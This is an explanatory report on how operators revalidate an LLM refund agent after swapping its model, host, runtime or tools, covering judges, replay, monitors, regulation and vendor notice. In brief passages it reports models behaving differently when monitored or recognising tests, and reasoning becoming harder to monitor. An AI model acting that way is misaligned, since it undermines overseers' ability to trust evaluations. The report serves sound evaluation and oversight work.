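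The sample has to include cases that the judge accepted. If the staff reviewed only rejections, they would never see the 84 wrong refunds that the judge passed. They also shouldn't know which version handled a case. For payments, the shop can use software instead of people to compare the amount in the payment company's records with the correct amount for each test case.

The judge's verdicts can still add a little information. Let $\bar d$ be the average difference between the versions according to the staff and $\bar z$ the average difference according to the judge. Li recommends an estimate of the form

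$$\hat D = \bar d_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar z_{\text{all}} - \bar z_{\text{sample}}),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the judge tracks the staff's results. Because the sample is random, the judge's bias cancels out on average. The saving is small. With 80 checked coding tasks, the method narrowed the confidence interval from 14.9 to 14.2 points.

The reference checks can be wrong too. Li had GPT-5.5 review some repairs with the official solution in view, and it disputed 23% of the failures that most judges had accepted. On AgentRewardBench, two experts agreed on only 89% of the runs that both labelled. The shop should therefore have two people check some of the same refunds.

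Some operators regularly rescore a fixed set of labelled outputs to see whether the judge has changed. This is worth doing, but it can't reveal errors the judge makes only on the new agent's outputs.

### Replaying recorded cases

Recorded cases are a cheap source of tests, because the shop already has thousands. A recording, or trace, contains the customer's messages, the old model's actions and the results of its tool calls. Replaying the broken-lamp case on a new model might go like this:

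1. The test software gives the new model the customer's message. The model asks to look up the order, as the old one did, and receives the recorded result.
2. The old model then issued a $60 refund. The new model instead asks the customer for a photograph of the lamp.
3. The recording contains no photograph, because nobody asked for one. The software can return an error, or it can ignore the request and continue with the next recorded step.
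4. If it continues, the new model sees a history in which it has already paid the refund. Its next action may be perfectly sensible in that situation, but it would not have created the situation.

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) replays recorded tool results. It accepts calls in a different order from the recording but returns an error for any call with no recorded counterpart, so a model that finds a new, valid route fails. The benchmark's leaderboard uses replay despite this drawback because results from live tools would depend on the day of the test.

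*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon models leave the recorded path by branching real runs of two small Qwen models working on SWE-bench repairs. At 30% or 70% of the way through a run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment by repeating the recorded actions, then let either the same model or the other one continue. Of the repeated actions, 99.99% produced the recorded return code, so faulty rebuilding can't explain the differences. The table gives the average share of the remaining recorded steps that the new run matched before it first diverged.

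| Change of model | Swap at 30% | Same model at 30% | Swap at 70% | Same model at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger | 3% | 27% | 34% | 63% |
| Larger to smaller | 8% | 74% | 39% | 86% |

About three quarters of the early swaps departed from the recording at the first action. The same-model runs show that some of this is ordinary variation, especially for the smaller model. Gonuguntla also counted any difference in a command's text as a departure, even if both commands did the same thing. A refund agent with three tools has fewer ways to depart than a coding agent.

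Gonuguntla then used each model's separate recorded runs to predict the results of the swaps. The predictions missed all three actual successes and included two that didn't happen. With so few successes, this is weak evidence of how often replay would mislead an operator whose agent usually succeeds.

Replay is still useful for testing a single step. The shop can give the new model the recorded history up to a customer's $350 claim and check only whether the model asks a supervisor. But the shop can't combine the results of such tests into a success rate for whole refunds.

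### Simulated tools and live sandboxes

To test refunds from start to finish, the shop needs an environment that responds to what the new model does. It can use simulated tools, which are programs that imitate the real ones, or a sandbox, which contains working copies of the tools, such as the payment company's test system, with test data. The shop resets the sandbox before each case.

| Method | If the new model takes a different action | Main weakness |
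|---|---|---|
| Recorded replay | No valid result exists | Later steps may test the wrong situation |
| Simulated tools | The simulation invents a result | The simulation may differ from the real tool |
| Live sandbox | A working tool carries it out | The data and outside services differ from real use |
| Shadow traffic | Its action has no effect on the case | The old version decides what happens next |

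Simulated tools are fast and can produce rare events on demand, such as a payment that times out after the money has left. But if the shop wrote its simulation for the old payment company and then switches to one that expects amounts in cents, the tests will all still pass even though every real refund will be for the wrong amount. Testing in a sandbox connected to the new company's own test system would probably reveal the error.

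Building a sandbox from old cases is hard because a recording shows only what the tools returned. tianpan.co's *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust* lists what is missing, including the agent's memory at the time and later changes to the database. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a way to rebuild the missing parts for coding agents. Its software repeats the original tool calls in the rebuilt environment, compares the results with the recorded ones, and repairs the environment where they differ. The shop could do the same with a copy of its order database before testing the new model on it. However, even a perfect match covers only the old model's calls, and the new model may make a call that depends on something missing from the copy.

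Shadow traffic means sending a copy of each live request to the new version while the old one handles the case. The inputs are current and real, but each new customer message answers something the old version wrote. As tianpan.co points out, the new version's replies therefore never affect what it has to handle next. The new version also must not have access to the real payment tool, or the customer may get two refunds.

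### Tests that fit the old model too closely

Many operators add a case to the regression suite each time the agent makes a mistake. After a year, the suite is a record of the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may have different ones. If the old model struggled with gift cards and the new one sends duplicate refunds, a suite made up mostly of gift card cases will give the new model a high score and miss the duplicate refunds.

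Choosing cases that the old model got wrong also exaggerates improvement. Suppose the suite contains 200 refunds that the old model once got wrong, and half of those failures happened by chance. On a rerun, the old model would get about 100 right. An equally good replacement might do the same and appear to have fixed half of the known failures. The shop should therefore rerun the old version on the same suite and add a fresh random sample of cases.

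Exact-match checks can make a good replacement look worse. A test that looks for "Your refund of $60 has been issued" will fail a model that writes "We've sent your $60 back". Tests of the agent's steps have the same problem. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes evaluators that compare a run with a single reference path, because many tasks have several valid solutions. For example, the new model may read the refund policy before looking up the order, which is also valid. The test should require a particular sequence only where the sequence matters, such as an identity check before a payment. Otherwise, it should check the final records and look for forbidden actions.

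A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In tests by AISI, models sometimes changed their performance depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Invented street names, round amounts or a claim of exactly $201 could reveal that the shop's customers are test cases. If only the new model detects this, it may appear more careful than the old one when it isn't. The shop can reduce the risk by copying the style and variety of real messages. Early in a staged release, it can also compare how often the new version attempts a forbidden refund in tests and in similar live cases. A much higher live rate would suggest that the tests were too easy to recognize or didn't resemble real cases.

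### Monitors need a new baseline

Many monitors raise an alarm when an agent departs from its normal behaviour, as measured on the old version. Suppose the old refund agent referred about 4% of cases to a supervisor, and the shop set an alarm for any day above 6%. A more cautious model that refers about 7% would trigger the alarm almost every day, and staff would soon ignore it. A missed fault is harder to notice. If a new model normally refers about 1%, a fault could triple that rate without triggering the alarm.

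A more elaborate monitor, proposed for banks by Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, follows the agent's written reasoning. An embedding model turns the reasoning from each run into a list of numbers. For the highest-risk agents, the average over at least 500 validated runs forms the baseline $g$, after people have reviewed at least 10% of them. The monitor compares it with the average $p_t$ over the 100 most recent live runs:

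$$D_t = 1 - \frac{g \cdot p_t}{\|g\|\,\|p_t\|}.$$

The result is zero when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as they move apart. To set the alarm threshold, the operator repeatedly draws two random samples from the validated set, one of 500 runs and one of 100, and calculates the distance between their averages. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these distances exceed. A result above the threshold leads to a human review, and a result more than 50% above it takes the agent out of service.

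Both the baseline and the threshold were calculated for the old model. A new model may phrase its reasoning differently while making the same decisions, which would set off false alarms. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj also warn that keeping the old baseline can give a false sense of coverage. After a new model version, they require the operator to discard the baseline and the recent live data, suspend the agent, and recalculate the baseline and threshold from new validation runs. Replacing the embedding model also invalidates the baseline, even if the agent hasn't changed.

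In a test on 17 simulated agents, with artificial numbers and no language model, the monitor flagged all seven agents that had received a large artificial shift and none of the other ten. This shows that the calculation can separate such groups, but not that it would detect a refund agent making worse decisions. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning may also become less informative with newer models, because visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

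The shop should base the monitor's new baseline on cases that people or reliable software have checked, not on everything in the first month of live use. If the new version overpaid some customers from the start, a monitor that learned from that month would treat the overpayments as normal. Until enough cases have been checked, the shop can rely on alarms that need no baseline, such as one for any payment that differs from the amount owed.

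### When the evaluation tool is retired

Vendors retire evaluation tools as well as models. OpenAI calls tests of model outputs essential when customers upgrade or try new models, but it is closing Evals, its product for running them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the closure on June 3, 2026, made existing tests read-only on October 31 and scheduled the dashboard and API to shut down on November 30. GPT-5's end date was 11 days after the scheduled shutdown, so customers who waited until December to test a replacement could no longer use Evals.

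OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool whose maker OpenAI agreed to buy in March 2026. In a migration guide published in June, OpenAI explains how to recreate each test by hand and warns that scores based on text similarity may differ between the two systems. It advises customers to validate any recreated grader, especially an LLM judge, before using it to decide whether a new version is worse.

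The vendor can also shut down the judge. GPT-5 mini, one of the judges in Li's study, has the same shutdown date as GPT-5, December 11. A company that used GPT-5 as its agent and GPT-5 mini as its judge on OpenAI's platform would have to replace the agent, the judge and the testing tool within two weeks. If the measured success rate then fell from 92% to 89%, the company couldn't tell which replacement caused the drop.

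It is better to change the tests, judges and monitors first, while the old agent still runs. The shop can score the same stored refunds with the old and new judges and compare both with its staff's decisions. Some disagreement is to be expected, because even an unchanged judge isn't fully consistent. When Li resubmitted 100 identical repairs, each judge repeated its earlier verdict on only 86% to 91% of them. After switching agents, the shop can score both versions with the new judge and check a sample from each. This works only if the shop has kept its test cases, the correct outcomes and the old agent's outputs outside the platform that is closing.

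## What do regulators and contracts require when a component changes?

The online shop largely decides for itself how much to retest when it replaces part of its refund agent. The GDPR may require it to review the risks to personal data, but no regulator has to approve the new model. Companies have less freedom if they make medical devices or medicines, use AI to screen job applicants in the European Union, or sell AI to the US government. The rules for these companies differ in legal force, and some rules exclude language models.

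| Rule | Legal force | Does it reach language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|
| US plans for changes to medical devices | Statute, with non-binding guidance on how to write a plan | Yes, if the agent is part of a device |
| EU manufacturing rules for medicines, Annex 11 | Guideline that inspectors use to apply binding law | Yes, like other computer systems |
| The same rules, Annex 22 (2025 draft) | None until adopted | Yes, but it keeps them out of critical tasks |
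| US guidance on banks' models | Guidance | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Yes, mainly in high-risk uses |
| US government contract clause on AI | Binding on contractors whose contracts include it | Yes, by name |
| Vendors' published notice periods | Binding if the customer's contract includes them | Yes |

### Changes approved in advance

The maker of a medical device usually needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Under the most common procedure, 510(k), the maker must apply again before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress added an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

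Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to find signs of a stroke in notes from emergency calls. The procedure would be:

1. In its application, the company lists the specific changes it plans to make, such as retraining the model on notes from more hospitals.
2. It writes a protocol for these changes, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the release to users.
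3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorizes the device, the plan becomes part of the authorization.
5. When the company later makes a listed change, it runs the tests in the protocol. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application, and it keeps the results in its quality records.
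6. If the new version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. A change that isn't on the list falls under the ordinary rule again.

The company therefore has to set its acceptance criteria before it sees any results, as in a well-run non-inferiority test. The FDA's guidance covers AI in device software generally, so it doesn't exclude language models, but it recommends listing specific changes that the company can verify and validate. Retraining the company's own model fits this description, but moving to a vendor's next model fits poorly because nobody outside the vendor knows what will be different. A plan also can't keep the old model available if its vendor retires it first.

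The EU AI Act also makes an exception for planned changes. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. A refund agent is not listed as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it or puts it into service under its own name, must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

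Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For hiring software, the provider can do the new assessment without an outside body.

If the online shop bought a hiring agent and replaced its model, the shop could become the provider. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. The shop would then take over the duties of the company that sold it the agent, including the new assessment.

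It is hard to know without testing whether a new model affects compliance. For example, the provider has to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and a new model that falls below that level probably affects compliance. A provider can avoid some of this uncertainty by describing the replacement and its tests in the first assessment. It would have to rely on the definition in Article 3(23), because swapping one fixed model for another doesn't fall under the separate exemption in Article 43(4), which covers systems that continue to learn after their release.

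These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay takes effect through an amending law, so an operator should check the consolidated text before relying on the new dates. The Act also exempts most systems already in use before the duties apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the model in an old hiring agent could therefore bring it under these duties for the first time.

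### A documented decision for every change

Annex 11 of the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines, in force since 2011, covers the computer systems that medicine manufacturers use. It requires manufacturers to change a system only under a defined procedure and to check periodically that the system is still in a valid state. It includes changes to a system's configuration, so it applies to a new runtime or tool as well as a new model.

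In July 2025, the Commission published drafts of a revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The draft Annex 22 restricts critical tasks, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, to models that are fixed and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or language models for such tasks, so an agent could not decide whether a batch of medicine is fit for sale. Manufacturers may use these models for non-critical tasks, such as helping to write training material, if qualified staff check that the output is suitable.

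The draft's rule on changes comes closer than any of the others to specifying how much revalidation a substitution needs. It covers changes to the model, the system around it and the whole process, including physical objects that the model receives as input, such as a new type of vial in front of a camera. The manufacturer has to document each change, decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to. This is the weak view of revalidation, in which some changes need no new tests, but with retesting as the default.

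US banks worked for years under SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as a forecast of loan losses. The agencies expected banks to have each model validated by people with some independence from its developers, to review it at least once a year, and to validate material changes. The same expectations applied to models bought from vendors, and banks needed a plan in case a vendor's model became unavailable.

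In April 2026, the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that changes the model in a customer-service agent therefore has no dedicated guidance on how much to retest. It must still control the risk under general supervisory rules, and it can still treat the swap as a material change in the SR 11-7 sense.

### The US government's contract clause

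In late September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for US federal agencies, issued a contract clause on AI, GSAR 552.239-7001. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts. It became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. The clause is a "class deviation" from GSA's regulations, which remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule.

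GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots and agentic systems among the covered products. Contractors' internal use of AI is exempt. Some duties extend to subcontractors that handle government data.

According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a contractor that wants to move an agent it sold to a federal agency to a new model must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the new model and its documentation while the old one is still running. This overlap must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

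In thirty days, the agency could run 550 cases on both models, enough for a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, and have staff check a sample of the results. It could not complete a slow staged release, which would take about three months for a workflow the size of the shop's.

The distinction between major and minor versions is also a poor guide to how much testing a model needs. Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 looks like a minor version change, but it lowered the score on Toloka's enterprise tasks. The first public draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), set the same two periods but did not define "major" or "minor".

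Another term requires the contractor to notify the agency within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or reduces performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects the contractor found. This applies even if the model's name stays the same, so it can cover unannounced changes.

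The seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that rarely tests has fewer changes to report. Even a contractor that does test may use too few cases for a substantial decline to be statistically significant, and could then reasonably conclude that it has not identified a change.

The clause reserves the agency's right to run its own automated assessments of the model, so the agency doesn't have to rely on the contractor's tests. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for these assessments. Zava points out that they may cover the system as deployed and configured for its users. Assessments of the whole system are much more useful than tests of the model alone because they include the runtime and the tools. For agents, the contractor must also provide a summary of recorded intermediate steps, including which model each request went to,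 as far as the system records this. An agency could use that summary to find refunds that a backup model handled.

These terms give the agency a chance to revalidate its workflow, but they don't require anyone to do it. They also don't specify how many park refunds the new model must resolve correctly. If the agency has no test cases of its own, the 30 days can pass without it gathering any evidence. The agency has some leverage because it can suspend use of the model at any time.

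When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and custom work unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. The deletion covers "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", so an agency changing contractors should save the old agent's test results and outputs beforehand.

### What changed between the drafts

GSA consulted on two drafts before it settled on these terms. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, compare the drafts of March and June. The duty to report a material decline within seven days is in both drafts and in the final clause, but other terms changed:

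| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with two exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Suppliers | The contractor is responsible for their compliance | Separate duties for four roles, such as developer and integrator | Duties depend on who handles government data |
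| Access to the new model | Reasonable effort, for 30 or 15 days | A minimum evaluation period, plus 30 days' notice of the replacement | Reasonable efforts, for 30 or 15 days |
| Right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system | No cap | A percentage left open for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

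Both drafts also required 30 days' notice before a contractor added a service provider, so moving the same model to a new host could have required notice. Neither Will nor Zava mentions this requirement when describing the final clause.

Many of the industry's objections concerned contractors' lack of control over the models they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only integrate or use somebody else's model and can't make its developer disclose information or change its standard terms. The clause overrides a contractor's own commercial terms but doesn't bind a developer who never agreed to it. The Coalition asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a developer refuses to cooperate. PSC (2026), another trade group, called the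 duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run without signing a contract.

GSA partly accepted this argument. The final clause requires contractors to use "best efforts" to vet their subcontractors. When a third party retires a model, the contractor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and use best efforts to provide access to a successor as soon as it becomes available. The minimum of 30 or 15 days, already qualified by "reasonable efforts", doesn't apply in that case. If the Coalition is right that most contractors depend on somebody else's model, this exception could cover most forced replacements.

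The Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Box, also argued that contractors can't bind the developers of the models they use. Its other main objections concerned the clause's scope, data ownership and the rules on unbiased AI, but it criticized the notice requirements too. According to *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), vendors update cloud services continuously and can't write to every contracting officer 30 days before each material change. BSA also warned that waiting 30 days to install an urgent security patch could leave government systems exposed, though the June draft had a separate rule for emergency changes that required immediate notice instead of 30 days' warning.

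BSA wanted to define a material change as one that harms security, data handling or functions the customer relies on, and to exclude routine feature updates and performance improvements. This would reduce the number of notices, but it works only if the vendor can tell whether a change is an improvement for every customer. A vendor would call the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 an improvement because it raised the average on all of Xu and Wu's benchmarks, so customers whose cases resembled the questions where results got reliably worse would receive no warning. BSA's proposal to publish changes in ordinary release notes seems more workable, as long as the notes appear before the change and name the affected versions.

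BSA also opposed the government's right to use undisclosed benchmarks, since contractors can't design a product to meet tests they haven't seen. It preferred public benchmarks, advance notice of tests and a limit on how often agencies run them. Secret test cases have the advantage that a contractor can't tune its system to pass them. An agency could keep the test cases secret but publish its acceptance criteria, so contractors would at least know what counts as a failure.

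Reactions to the final clause were more favourable. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement, while the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still saw terms that could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that agencies may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined. An agency could reject a replacement model on that ground even if it processes every park refund correctly.

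### How much notice vendors give

Private customers have to rely on their own contracts and on what vendors promise everyone. The notice periods vary widely:

| Component | Time customers get |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Six months |
| OpenAI's preview models | Sometimes only about two weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days |
| Models hosted by Databricks | 30 or 90 days |
| Google's Antigravity agent | 18 days from the new version to the old one's shutdown |
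| Box's agent configurations | Six months to test and switch |

Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30 and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement, according to Zava. If the park agency's contractor had used Sonnet 4.5 and taken the full five business days to pass on the notice, the agency would have heard on October 7 and had 54 days left, still enough for a 30-day test. With a preview model and only two weeks' notice, the same delay would use up half the notice period.

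Notice of a model's retirement doesn't guarantee time to test its replacement. If the successor came out three weeks before the shutdown, six months' notice would still leave only three weeks to compare the two models. Zava therefore advises buyers to ask when the evaluation period starts and which service they can call during it.

Box regularly updates the default models in its AI products, but customers can keep using a fixed version of an agent's configuration. Box promises to support each version for at least 12 months and to give customers six months to test and move to the next one. One published configuration specifies the prompt, model, temperature and embedding model, so a customer who keeps that version holds all four constant.

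The promise has an exception for circumstances outside Box's control, such as the retirement of the underlying model. That configuration uses GPT-5 mini to answer questions, and OpenAI will shut GPT-5 mini down on December 11, 2026. Unless Box can run the model elsewhere, customers who chose the fixed version for its stability will have to change it anyway.

A vendor may be free to shorten the notice period on its website if the customer's contract doesn't include it or lets the vendor change its policies at will. The shop could ask for terms like GSA's when it renews a contract, as Zava recommends, though it has far less bargaining power than the federal government. Access to the new model while the old one still works would help it more than a longer notice period without such access. The shop should also ask for notice of changes to the runtime, host and tools, since notice of model changes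 alone wouldn't cover a payment tool that switches from dollars to cents.

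## When is full, partial or no revalidation needed?

Laws and contracts mostly leave operators to decide how much to retest after a substitution. If the online shop tests too little, customers may get wrong refunds. If it repeats every test after every change, the testing may cost more than the agent saves. The four main approaches to this decision each work badly for some kinds of change.

### Suspend the agent at every change, or scale testing to the risk?

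Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj set the strictest rule, requiring banks to suspend an agent after every model change until it passes validation again. They allow no waiver in the two highest of their three risk tiers, which are based on how much harm an agent could do, how closely people oversee it and how powerful its tools are. The rule also covers prompt changes. Software suspends the agent if the fingerprint of the prompt in use differs from that of the registered prompt.

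The best argument for this rule is that the provider decides when a model changes, so a new version may never trigger the bank's change procedure. The agent can then move money before anyone has reviewed its behaviour. A rule without exceptions also prevents a manager who wants the agent back online from calling the change minor.

But suspension is disruptive. In Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, an agent that fails validation also blocks every agent that relies on its output, and in their simulation one failure stopped six of the other 16 agents. Suspension also has little benefit when the old model is still available, because the operator can keep using it while testing the new one. The rule is most useful when a provider redirects requests without asking, but a change under the same version name wouldn't trigger it.

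Burugupalli and colleagues scale the evidence to the risk instead. Their VITAL framework calculates a score,

$$R = A \times M_{\text{reversibility}} \times M_{\text{transparency}} \times M_{\text{patient}},$$

where $A$ ranges from 1 for an agent that only retrieves information to 10 for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The multipliers for reversibility and transparency range from 1 to 1.5, and the one for patients from 1 to 3. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 high, 20 to 35 very high, and anything above that critical. Outside drug development, an operator can replace the patient multiplier with one for other consequences.

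The refund agent might get 7 for carrying out approved kinds of action, 1.5 because refunds are hard to recover, 1 because the shop logs every step, and 1.25 for the consequences. Its score would be 13.1, or high risk. An agent that only summarizes the refund policy for staff would score about 2 and need far less testing. The main advantage of this approach is that it matches testing to risk, whereas a uniform rule would require the same amount for both agents.

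Burugupalli and colleagues based VITAL on 113 publications, a comparison of existing standards, and interviews with 18 experts between January and March 2026. They applied it to four uses, two of them based on real systems at AstraZeneca, which funded the work. This is reasonable evidence about what a validation should cover, but it doesn't show that operators who follow VITAL catch more harmful changes. The team plans to evaluate the framework on three to five systems over 12 to 18 months.

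The multipliers are illustrative, and the results depend on them. When Burugupalli and colleagues used a narrower range of multipliers, three of their four examples dropped one risk category. With those values, the refund agent would score 9.6 and become moderate risk.

A bigger problem for substitutions is that the score depends on how the agent is used, not on what is being replaced. The refund agent scores 13.1 whether the shop replaces the model or the courier's booking tool. VITAL requires revalidation after "material" changes, but the score doesn't show which changes are material.

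### Rely on a fixed suite, or on a cautious release?

A third approach is to make the test simple enough to repeat after every update. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that help industrial plants recover from faults such as a blocked pipe. The model proposes a recovery action, and a separate software validator accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model receives the reason and tries again. If it runs out of attempts, a conventional safety procedure takes over.

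At every model update, the operator replays a fixed set of recorded faults and checks whether the validator accepts the new model's proposals. Because the wording of the proposals doesn't affect the result, the test needs few resources, is repeatable, and avoids the errors of an LLM judge. The same validator also protects the plant in live use.

Any error the validator can't detect goes unnoticed in both testing and live use. A validator that checks only rules can confirm that a temperature setting is permitted, but not that the cooling system can reach it. A simulation can check whether the setting is reachable, but it takes longer and may be inaccurate. For refunds, software can compare a payment with the order, but it can't tell whether the lamp arrived broken. The shop should also count attempts, because a new model that needs three tries for each accepted proposal is worse than one that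 needs a single try.

Vyas and colleagues expect a model update to break the output format more often than it harms the reasoning, but they give no performance figures to support this. Their expectation fits the formatting errors that Xu and Wu found in GPT-5.6 Sol, but not Toloka's tests, where the main problem was correctly formatted calls that did the wrong thing.

The fourth approach is to release the new version to one team and watch the results, as Tetrate's customers do with automatic model selection. This exposes the new version to real cases, including kinds that nobody thought to test, and the small scale limits the damage. The approach makes sense for a tool that drafts text for staff. It is a poor way to discover that an agent discloses phone numbers, because an outsider will already have received one by the time the problem is found. One team's cases may also be easier than other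 teams'.

An operator can combine these approaches by deciding how much to test based on the workflow's risk, getting much of the evidence from a fixed suite, and using a limited release to find what the suite missed. Suspension is a sensible default when an unexpected change has already reached a high-risk agent. But the operator still needs a way to tell which parts of the old evidence a change affects.

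### A change-impact analysis

A change-impact analysis starts from the claims that the operator validated. For each claim $j$, let $D_j$ be the set of components it depends on, and let $S$ be the set of components that the substitution changes. If

$$D_j \cap S = \varnothing,$$

the old evidence for that claim still holds. Otherwise the operator needs new evidence, and the harm from a failure determines how much. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

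| Claim | Depends on | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund above $200 without approval | Code in the payment tool | Lost money that is hard to recover |
| No unapproved total above $200 through several payments | Model, instructions, runtime, payment tool | The same |
| No second payment after a timeout | Model, runtime, payment tool | The same |
| The courier gets only an order number and an address | Model, instructions, runtime, courier's tool | A disclosure that nobody can undo |
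| The host keeps no conversations | Host's contract and settings | A possible breach of privacy law |
| At least 90% of refunds correct | Everything | Wrong refunds, some of which staff can correct |

Any claim that depends on the model also depends on its host, because hosts can change a model's output. A team that isn't sure whether a claim depends on a component should assume it does.

The set $S$ can be larger than the name of the change suggests. For example, Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Claude Fable 5 (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A customer who moved to Fable 5 from a Claude model without this requirement would have changed both the model and the host's handling of the data. The shop therefore has to read the new model's terms even if it stays with the same company.

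The analysis also shows where extra code would save later testing. If the payment tool added up all refunds on an order, the second claim would depend only on that tool, and the shop wouldn't have to retest that claim with every new model. Zhou similarly divides an AI feature into safety rules, the software that manages the model, and the surrounding application, each with its own tests. An operator can then rerun the tests for the part that changed, plus a few that cover the whole system.

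### Minimum evidence for each type of change

The table below combines the research and schemes described above, but it is not a standard. It assumes the agent can spend money or disclose personal data.

| Change | Revalidation | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | Full, except for limits in unchanged code | Authority and privacy cases; comparison with the old version and test of the acceptance criterion; results from both versions checked by staff; check of stored memory; new monitor baseline; limited release |
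| New version in the same family | Full, with the same exception | The same tests, starting with the existing prompt |
| Same model on a new host | Partial | Contract and data settings; format and timing of tool calls; regression suite on both hosts; limited release |
| Runtime update | Partial, or full for a different runtime | Permissions, approvals, retries and stopping rules; long cases; outgoing data; regression suite |
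| New tool vendor | Partial | Limits, units, defaults, errors and repeated requests; whole cases that use the tool; contract and data settings |
| Silent change | Partial at first | Regression suite with authority and privacy cases, compared with stored results; full if a claim fails or the vendor confirms a new model |

A new version in the same model family needs as much revalidation as a model from a different family, because a shared name is weak evidence that it will perform as well. In Toloka's tests, for example, GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5. A sequential test can still finish early if the new version is clearly better.

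In the partial cases, operators should use the regression suite's results to decide whether to go further. If results on the new host differ from those on the old host by more than repeated runs normally vary, the operator should treat the change as a new model. An operator whose agent only drafts text that a person checks can reasonably do less in every row.

No revalidation is needed when the change affects none of the claims and the operator can explain why. Suppose the payment company adds a function for gift vouchers. If the runtime gives the model only the tool definitions the shop has saved, and the agent's account can't issue vouchers, the new function can't affect refunds. The shop should record this reason and check that the saved definitions are still in use.

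Silent changes are difficult because the operator may not know about them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that limited the model's help with developing advanced AI models. After complaints, the company made these safeguards visible and apologized, Fortune (2026) reports. Earlier in the year, developers had also complained that unannounced changes to Claude Code had made it worse. Anthropic promised that its programming interface would give a reason for each request Fable 5 refused, according to a company post that the developer Simon Willison quotes. The shop can count these reasons and investigate if refusals suddenly increase.

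### Three substitutions in the refund agent

Suppose the shop, at different times, replaces Claude Opus 5 with Opus 5.5, moves the same model to a cheaper host, and switches to a payment company that expects amounts in cents. In the table, "suite" means the shop reruns the regression suite and tests further only if the results differ.

| Claim | Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | Cheaper host | New payment company |
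|---|---|---|---|
| No single refund above $200 | Keep evidence | Keep evidence | Retest |
| No unapproved total above $200 | Retest | Suite | Retest |
| No second payment after a timeout | Retest | Suite | Retest |
| Limited data to the courier | Retest | Suite | Suite |
| No stored conversations | Check the new model's terms | Check contract and settings | Keep evidence for the host |
| At least 90% correct | Retest | Suite | Retest |

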